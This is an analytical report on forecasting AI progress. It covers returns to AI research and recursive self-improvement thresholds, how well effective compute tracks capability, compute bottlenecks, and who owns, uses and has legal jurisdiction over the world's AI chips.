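Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing efficiency's yearly growth rate of 0.92 in natural logarithms (2.5x) by 0.86 for research staff (about 2.4x). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, the paper combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. It estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI can't yet do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold, though it depends on those tasks representing real AI research.

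Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Both conditions held in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. This rate is therefore the most useful thing to measure, and it is also the one researchers currently disagree about most.

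### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, estimates whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or compute. This requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of software on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is growth in software efficiency divided by growth in research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use 3x a year for both, so the return equals 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to many benchmarks. On this measure, the third factor is about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

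They compare this with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x speed-up from a later model, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate their speed-up and coding is only part of research. A 2x speed-up would be about 4% per point. But the effect per point is probably rising as models improve, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

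The threshold depends on uncertain growth rates. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and the other assumptions stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, which Anthropic's 9% would exceed. But research inputs may be growing faster than the assumed 3x a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

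METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle whether the condition is met. The condition concerns how much each further improvement in AI speeds up research, but the estimate measures how much faster progress is now. It also doesn't separate out gains from more chips and staff.

Even if AI progress passes the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI could speed up work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, long before it speeds up progress in messier fields.

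In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. This suggests agents quickly run out of easy ideas, although the experiment covered only one task.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as current models. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the number an AI agent uses to do one researcher's daily work. With that many researchers, a developer would have far more ideas than it could test.

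A fixed supply of chips could limit the experiments needed to test ideas, even as software becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer can run 100 experiments a year, each using 1% as many operations as its largest training run. If software efficiency doubles, both the experiments and the largest run achieve twice as much with the same chips. But if experiments must stay at 1% of the largest run's size to be informative, the developer can still run only 100 a year. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow with the largest run.

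It is unclear whether limited computing power for experiments would hold back automated researchers. Developers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and better research could improve these predictions. But small experiments can also mislead, as they did before the Chinchilla paper corrected earlier scaling laws. Automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, which the AI Futures Model includes through research taste, or shift to work that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves out this shift, and Lifland thought the omission made its estimates of progress after full coding automation somewhat too slow.

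Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experiment compute with research labour by looking at how companies' use of each changed with relative prices. The results were inconclusive, ranging from labour and compute being needed in fixed proportions to each being a good substitute for the other. Kwa assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat, even with fixed compute. In the AI Futures Model, a developer with fixed experiment compute eventually gains almost nothing from more coding labour. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so its 49% isn't evidence that compute won't be a bottleneck.

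Training time is another limit. Large runs can take three months or more, although AI developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Local opposition is also slowing data-centre construction, and developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits matter less if AI can improve quickly on existing chips, which is the point in dispute.

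METR had unusually good access to evidence on this question at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

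## How well does effective compute track what AI systems can do?

Forecasters who use effective compute assume that more of it makes AI systems more capable. This is to some extent true by definition, because they usually count any improvement that physical compute can't explain as software efficiency. If a model is unexpectedly good, they conclude that its software was efficient and that its effective compute was therefore high. It would be circular to then explain the model's performance by its high effective compute.

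### Compute figures inferred from capability

Some estimates of physical compute are also based on capability. Many developers don't disclose enough for outsiders to work out a model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores for several closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then read off the compute matching the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴.

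Estimating a model's compute from its benchmark scores is reasonable, but anyone who plots capability against these estimates will find a close relationship whether or not one exists. For example, Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 60 times Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵. With the slope from their regression, the lower figure would cut compute's contribution to frontier progress from 2.9 to 1.5 in log-odds and remove the strange result that GPT-4.5 was very inefficient for an OpenAI model. But the lower figure fits so well because Epoch AI derived it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores.

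Effective compute can explain capability only when researchers measure at least one of its parts separately. Saying after the fact that GPT-4 had about a million times the effective compute of GPT-2 fairly summarizes progress but doesn't explain it. Researchers can test the effect of C without estimating S by comparing models that one developer trained with the same methods and different amounts of compute. They can also measure S in controlled experiments, as the MIT researchers did when they trained LSTMs and transformers side by side. Forecasts also avoid the circularity if the forecaster fixes the growth of S from past data and projects C from chips and spending. Such a forecast can turn out to be wrong, as Cotra's did about software.

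### Training compute and time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues compared models with the same methods as part of a study of what a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, S × C. In growth rates (natural logarithms per year), this gives

growth of Y = h × (growth of C + growth of S)

where h is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Their second assumption is that software progress depends on experiment compute, X, and gets harder as software improves. After a while, this settles down to

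growth of S = (λ/β) × growth of X

where λ is how strongly progress responds to experiment compute and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then

growth of Y = h × (1 + λ/β) × g

so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Suppose that horizons double every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, horizons double only every 14 months. Going from a four-hour horizon to one of about 167 hours, a working month, would then take more than six years instead of about three.

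This result requires h to be constant, so that a given percentage increase in compute has the same effect on small and large models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how well each model's compute was divided between parameters and data raised this to 95%. The relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute.

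This is decent evidence that training compute lengthens time horizons when methods don't change. But it comes from only two families, and it doesn't test the more doubtful assumption that experiment compute drives software progress. If software progress came mostly from talented researchers, slower growth in compute would affect it much less. Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the model, using an estimate that it makes up about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The reduction is still large partly because they held staff growth at 1.6x a year, far below the growth in compute. If AI systems became good substitutes for researchers, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than that. The study assumes this doesn't happen, which excludes the self-sustaining acceleration that is the main focus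 of the newest forecasting models.

### Delays if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, in their forecast. These projections imply that OpenAI's compute will grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The researchers then compared the resulting time horizons with a simple continuation of the trend.

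| Time horizon | Success rate | Effect of extra compute | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | constant | 2 years |
| 1 week | 50% | shrinks with scale | 7 years |
| 1 month | 50% | constant | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| 1 month | 80% | constant | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The second row assumes that h falls as models get larger, in line with the levelling off in the data. This assumption turns a two-year delay into a seven-year one, so the length of the delay depends heavily on a slight bend in the data from two model families.

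Recent data also cast some doubt on the prediction that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. The study used the seven-month doubling time, but METR (2026) has since measured 131 days for models released from 2023 onwards. If the two were strictly proportional, compute that used to grow 4x a year would now have to grow more than 9x a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Because hardware is getting cheaper, the number of operations grows somewhat faster than spending, but probably not by 9x a year.

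Time horizons may have grown faster recently because developers expanded reinforcement learning very quickly while it was still a small part of their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons now grow about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. If growth does slow, the study's proportional rule may work again. But the recent acceleration shows that changes in how developers use compute can matter as much as changes in the amount they have.

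### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. Ho and colleagues built its underlying scale without using compute or release dates, so a relationship with compute is a real finding. Within each of the three Llama families, with four models each, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though the slope for Llama 3.1 was only about 60% of the slope for LLaMA 2.

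These slopes also show that raw compute alone cannot explain all of recent progress. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At the average slope of 0.168, a developer using GPT-4's methods would need about 500 times GPT-4's training compute to close that gap. That is about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run it knows of. The three separate slopes give estimates from about 200 to 6,000 times GPT-4's compute. Better methods, including those that use more compute after training, must therefore account for much of the difference.

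Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons are strongly correlated. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Time horizons therefore seem to measure something broader than skill at METR's particular tasks.

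Both measures still reduce many abilities to one number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Effective compute can't explain such differences if each model has only one value. The index also doesn't show whether a model can do a job. In November, Epoch AI gave real work from its own staff to six models, including the two with the highest index scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

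Time horizons depend heavily on which tasks researchers include. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at between a month and several years on software tasks that AI can check easily and that need few new ideas, around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. This judgement is tentative and based on a small number of projects, but it means that a forecast for "AI that can do month-long tasks" could be off by years if it doesn't specify the kind of task.

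### GPT-5 and the return to smaller training runs

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet GPT-5, which came out about six months later, scores 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. Similarly, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

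These cases are strong evidence against using physical training compute alone to predict capability. They don't refute effective compute, since one can always say that GPT-5's software was more efficient. But even if GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had used equal training compute, the average Llama slope implies that software efficiency rose about 28-fold in six months. Nobody would have predicted that from the usual estimates of 3x to 10x a year, so effective compute can describe the jump between the two models but would have been a poor way to forecast it.

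The best reply is to count all the compute used to develop a model, not just the final run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research and development compute to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Much of that compute would have gone into finding better training methods. Counting it preserves the link between compute and capability at the level of a whole company, which is the level Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses, but not at the level of individual models.

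Epoch AI also expected the shift to smaller runs to be temporary. It thought OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, and that spending more compute on it would have delayed GPT-5 in a competitive market. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Redwood Research likewise expected training compute to increase substantially across the industry in 2026, mostly for pre-training, with large returns. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check Epoch AI's prediction.

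### Compute used after training

A developer can also improve performance by letting a trained model use more compute on each problem. In Redwood Research's projects, an AI system first wrote tests for a piece of software, then spent a long time improving the software until it passed them. The system made poor decisions fairly often, but it usually recovered because the tests exposed its mistakes. It completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on large software projects. On a machine-learning task where progress required good ideas, it completed the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of human work. The extra compute helped most when the system could easily check its work.

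This is a serious problem for forecasts that look only at training, because the supply of inference compute is growing quickly and developers are learning to use it better. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6x. The first figure is larger because it includes improvements in memory and in communication between chips, which matter a lot for agents but are left out of a count of operations.

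Inference compute explains only part of recent progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their estimate for Astra is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on their tests, but it suggests that training has been improving models faster than expected, even without long written reasoning.

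The natural fix is to treat capability as depending on both effective training compute and inference compute. A forecaster can hold one constant, for instance by asking what a model can do for the cost of hiring a person to do the same task. Redwood Research uses roughly this budget in its estimates of time horizons. But a forecast then has to project inference spending as well. It also needs reliable estimates of how well each type of compute replaces the other, and these hardly exist outside simple games.

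### Teachers and missing disclosures

A distilled model's measured compute also depends on whether the count includes its teacher. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher and 10²⁵ FLOP to train a student on its outputs. A database would list the student at 10²⁵ FLOP, although producing it from scratch, including the teacher, took at least 11 times as much. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among ten such students, each student's total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Which figure is right depends on the question. Someone who already has access to the teacher needs only the compute to train the student, while someone starting with nothing must train the teacher too.

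Developers rarely disclose whether they used another model to help train a new one. An exception is Amodei's statement that Anthropic didn't use a larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers are disclosing less about training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. There appear to be no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Informal guesses put the largest runs at a little over 10²⁷ FLOP, but the developers haven't confirmed them. Inferring compute from benchmark scores no longer works well either. Epoch AI didn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute, or for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better software would have made the estimate too high.

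Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can divide recent progress between compute and software. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher on the index than GPT-5. Using Ho and colleagues' average slope, that gain corresponds to roughly 25 to 55 times as much effective compute. If OpenAI used five times as much physical compute for Astra as for GPT-5, software efficiency rose by a factor of about 5 to 11. If it used the same amount, software accounts for the entire gain.

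### Gains that expire and new paradigms

Forecasters usually multiply yearly gains in software efficiency together, so 3x a year becomes 243x after five years. Some critics argue that this greatly overstates progress, because many improvements help only the models and tests in use when they were developed. For example, a technique for filtering text may stop helping once models are large enough to need all the text available, and post-training aimed at one benchmark may not help at all on the next.

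Suppose each year's threefold gain is the product of two gains of about 1.7x, only one of which lasts. If researchers compare each year's methods with the previous year's on that year's tests, they will measure 3x every time. But if they compare the newest methods with those from five years ago, they will find only 27x, the product of five lasting gains and one temporary one. A forecaster who multiplied the five yearly figures would get 243x, which is nine times too high.

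Two of the largest gains, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, became more valuable as training runs grew. But in the controlled experiments, smaller improvements didn't multiply as expected, which is some evidence for the critics. Nobody has measured what share of recent gains will carry over to future frontier models. The problem is probably modest for forecasts of a year or two, but serious for forecasts that multiply software gains over a decade.

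The old methods might also be unable to match a new approach to AI with any amount of compute, and the old base would then give no finite value for the new approach's effective compute. Forecasters can choose a new base, but only once the new approach exists. Reasoning models were a milder version of this problem. Someone who extrapolated Ho and colleagues' capability scores in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores, even though every model that advanced the frontier after October was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration around April 2024, but this finding is tentative because their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

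### Calendar time and other alternatives

The simplest alternative to effective compute is to extrapolate capability by date alone, which works better for predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead. Ho and colleagues' late-2025 estimate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 to 16 points a year on the published index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, so the actual rate was about 15 points a year. A forecaster using effective compute would have needed both models' training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published, and the rate of software progress, for which estimates range from 2x to 50x a year.

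Time horizons are easier to connect to useful work than index points, which mean little by themselves. They are better for predicting when AI could take over a type of project, if the test tasks resemble that work. But a horizon measures capability, so it can't explain why capability is rising. People who extrapolate horizons also rely on calendar time.

Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than capability, and it should help predict how much compute a company can afford next. But it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt new tools, so it is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Measured research speed-up is the most relevant variable for predicting whether AI will accelerate its own development, but estimates of it differ widely, as the gap between Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's study showed. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on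 coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, which shows how much they use these tools but not how much faster their research goes.

Effective compute is most useful for predicting what would happen if the inputs changed. A calendar trend gives the same forecast whether chip supply doubles or stops growing. This limitation could soon matter, because longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and developers can't keep lengthening them indefinitely. If developers don't compensate with more chips, growth in training compute could slow after 2027. A forecaster using effective compute can account for this by lowering the growth of C, although the length of the delay would still depend on how much software progress relies on compute for experiments.

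## Who holds the world's AI compute, and whose law applies to it?

Forecasters treat the world's AI chips as a single supply of compute, but a government that wants to regulate them has to deal with particular companies in particular places. The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it, and either may be based outside the country where the chip is located. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceX has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Both companies are American, but Oracle, which is also American, rents chips to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The owner of those chips is therefore subject to American law and the user to Chinese law.

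Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated. Most of the hardware is in the United States, and the rest is spread thinly over dozens of other countries.

### Who owns the chips

The best public data on who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. It then estimates each owner's share from company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, these chips make up the large majority of the world's AI compute.

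To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it works better for training than for running models.

Epoch AI finds that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. The earlier figure is less reliable because the data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips begin only in 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of these came from chips it had designed.

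The combined share is probably more accurate than the split between the five companies. Nvidia has repeatedly reported that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, which limits how wrong the total can be. The split relies on analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, which Epoch AI extended to 2025. Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. For example, it attributes all of the Colossus 2 data centre to SpaceX, although outside investors own part of it.

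Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total of about 20 million already includes them under other owners. Counting them as Chinese instead would raise China's share to 8 or 9% at the median and about 13% at the top of the range, still far behind the hyperscalers.

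### Who uses them

Companies that own a lot of compute don't necessarily train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

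| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is based on the electrical power that it has disclosed for its data centres. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies use their chips for other things too. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves many outside customers. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

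The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%, though a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

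The rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to other kinds of AI, such as video generation, biology and recommendation systems. A government that regulated only the five frontier developers would therefore leave most AI compute outside its rules. This matters little if the rules concern only the largest training runs, but more if they are meant to cover everyone who could train or run a dangerous model.

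The frontier developers' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is a calculation, not a forecast, and the developers couldn't sustain that growth for long without much more chip production. But if the illustration is even roughly right, the use of compute will become more concentrated over the next few years.

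### Where the chips are

The best recent figures on where AI compute is located come from customs records. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

Customs records can miss hardware that is traded illegally. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling could explain the gap.

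People still often quote older shares. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the EU, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Such figures come from counting individual AI supercomputers. The main study of this kind, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers only part of the world's systems. It found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, now play a marginal role in AI. China's figure is especially doubtful, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound.

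Compute looks far more dispersed when we count places instead of chips. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu surveyed nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which divide their services into "cloud regions", each a cluster of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. The United States had 26 of them, China 22 and the EU 27.

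By this count, the United States has only a fifth of the world's AI cloud regions. This differs from the 72% because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a few hundred thousand. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same method, names this as the method's main limitation. The count shows where a customer can rent AI chips locally, but not how much compute a country has. Access is also uneven, since Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips from these providers, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

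A data centre's location also doesn't determine who uses it. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, so many customers of American cloud companies are abroad.

### Data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked who runs the data centres that other countries host. They gathered data on 775 projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, and recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power because few projects disclose how many chips they have.

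| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (excluding Chinese operators) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the largest. They accounted for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator the researchers could identify. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, had Chinese operators but no American ones.

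The paper puts the share of investment under foreign operators at about 53% by adding the American and Chinese shares. But about four of the five percentage points in the Chinese share are for data centres inside China, where Chinese companies aren't foreign, so the figure should be about 49%.

The data also have larger problems. They end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and include unbuilt projects. The researchers found projects by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured government-promoted projects over ordinary commercial ones. The operator is unknown for 36% of the investment, so the true American share could be well above or below the study's figure. The study is good evidence that building a data centre at home often doesn't put a domestic company in charge of it, but its percentages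 are rough.

### How much do governments hold?

Governments own some AI compute directly, mostly in public supercomputers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating these as equivalent to private clusters or cloud regions, because each gives access to different people. For example, a government can use a public supercomputer for its own research and testing, but it has no automatic right to use a private cluster on its territory.

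Japan's ABCI 3.0, which opened to users in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so ABCI 3.0 has roughly 0.03% of the world's AI compute and less than half a percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even so, at 40% of its stated peak speed, it could in about 100 days carry out as many operations as GPT-4's training run used, if its operators used it for nothing else. With methods ten times as efficient as GPT-4's, it would need about ten days to reach the same effective compute.

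State-backed programmes are larger than public supercomputers, but companies usually own the hardware. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for projects meant to make countries outside the United States more capable or independent in AI. Such projects made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Although governments promote the projects, smaller cloud companies own many of the chips. The label is therefore weak evidence of who can decide what runs on a data centre, though it does show who wanted it built.

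Epoch AI's data don't list state-backed programmes separately, but they do put an upper limit on the programmes' combined share. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies just over 5%, CoreWeave about 4% and SpaceX about 3%. All other owners hold the remaining 17% or so, including smugglers' customers, small cloud companies and public supercomputers. The state-backed programmes of the Gulf, Europe and India together account for only part of that 17%, not counting any projects where a hyperscaler or CoreWeave owns the chips.

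Some published rankings give much larger figures, especially for the Gulf. For example, Voronoi (2025) lists the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. The Emirati figure alone is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Voronoi also lists only about 188,000 chips for the country, so each would have to be as fast as 120 H100s. The ranking can't describe working hardware, and probably includes campuses that developers have only announced.

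Deloitte predicts that governments and companies will commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026, and that the share run by companies outside the United States and China will double from 10% by 2030. Such commitments can take years to become working data centres, and some never do. Of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' data, 12% had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations. The rate was 30% in Malaysia, 25% in France and 10% in India.

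India also shows how hard it is to tell who controls AI compute. It is one of several countries, along with Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where the researchers found over $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some may have domestic operators, while others may not have announced an operator.

China is the main country trying to replace American chips with its own. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by official sales and rated speed. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's total for China includes chips that companies bought, so it isn't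 an estimate of what the Chinese government owns.

### Three tests of jurisdiction

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions that people often combine when they ask whether a country controls its compute:

- Is the data centre on the country's territory?
- Does the company that provides the compute come from that country?
- Does the company that sells the chips come from that country?

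The first two correspond to established principles of international law described by Richardson and colleagues. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that occurs within its borders or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data to the government wherever the data are stored.

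Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that Oracle operates. Malaysia has a claim because the data centre is on its territory. The United States has a claim through Oracle, and a weaker one through Nvidia. China has a claim on the customer, though none of the three tests includes that claim. If an American court ordered Oracle to hand over the customer's records and Malaysian law forbade it, Oracle would have to break one country's law or the other's, unless the two governments had an agreement.

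A government can therefore have a legal claim over compute without controlling it. Its control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements with other governments. The host government can send inspectors to the data center. The provider's home government usually has to act through the provider. The chip vendor's home government has the least control once the chips have left the country, because a vendor doesn't normally decide what its customers do with them. That government's main power is over future sales, which it can restrict through export controls.

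Some governments have started to write these distinctions into policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the work is. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products that give foreign customers more control over where data are stored and how models run. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products provide some domestic control but often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it.

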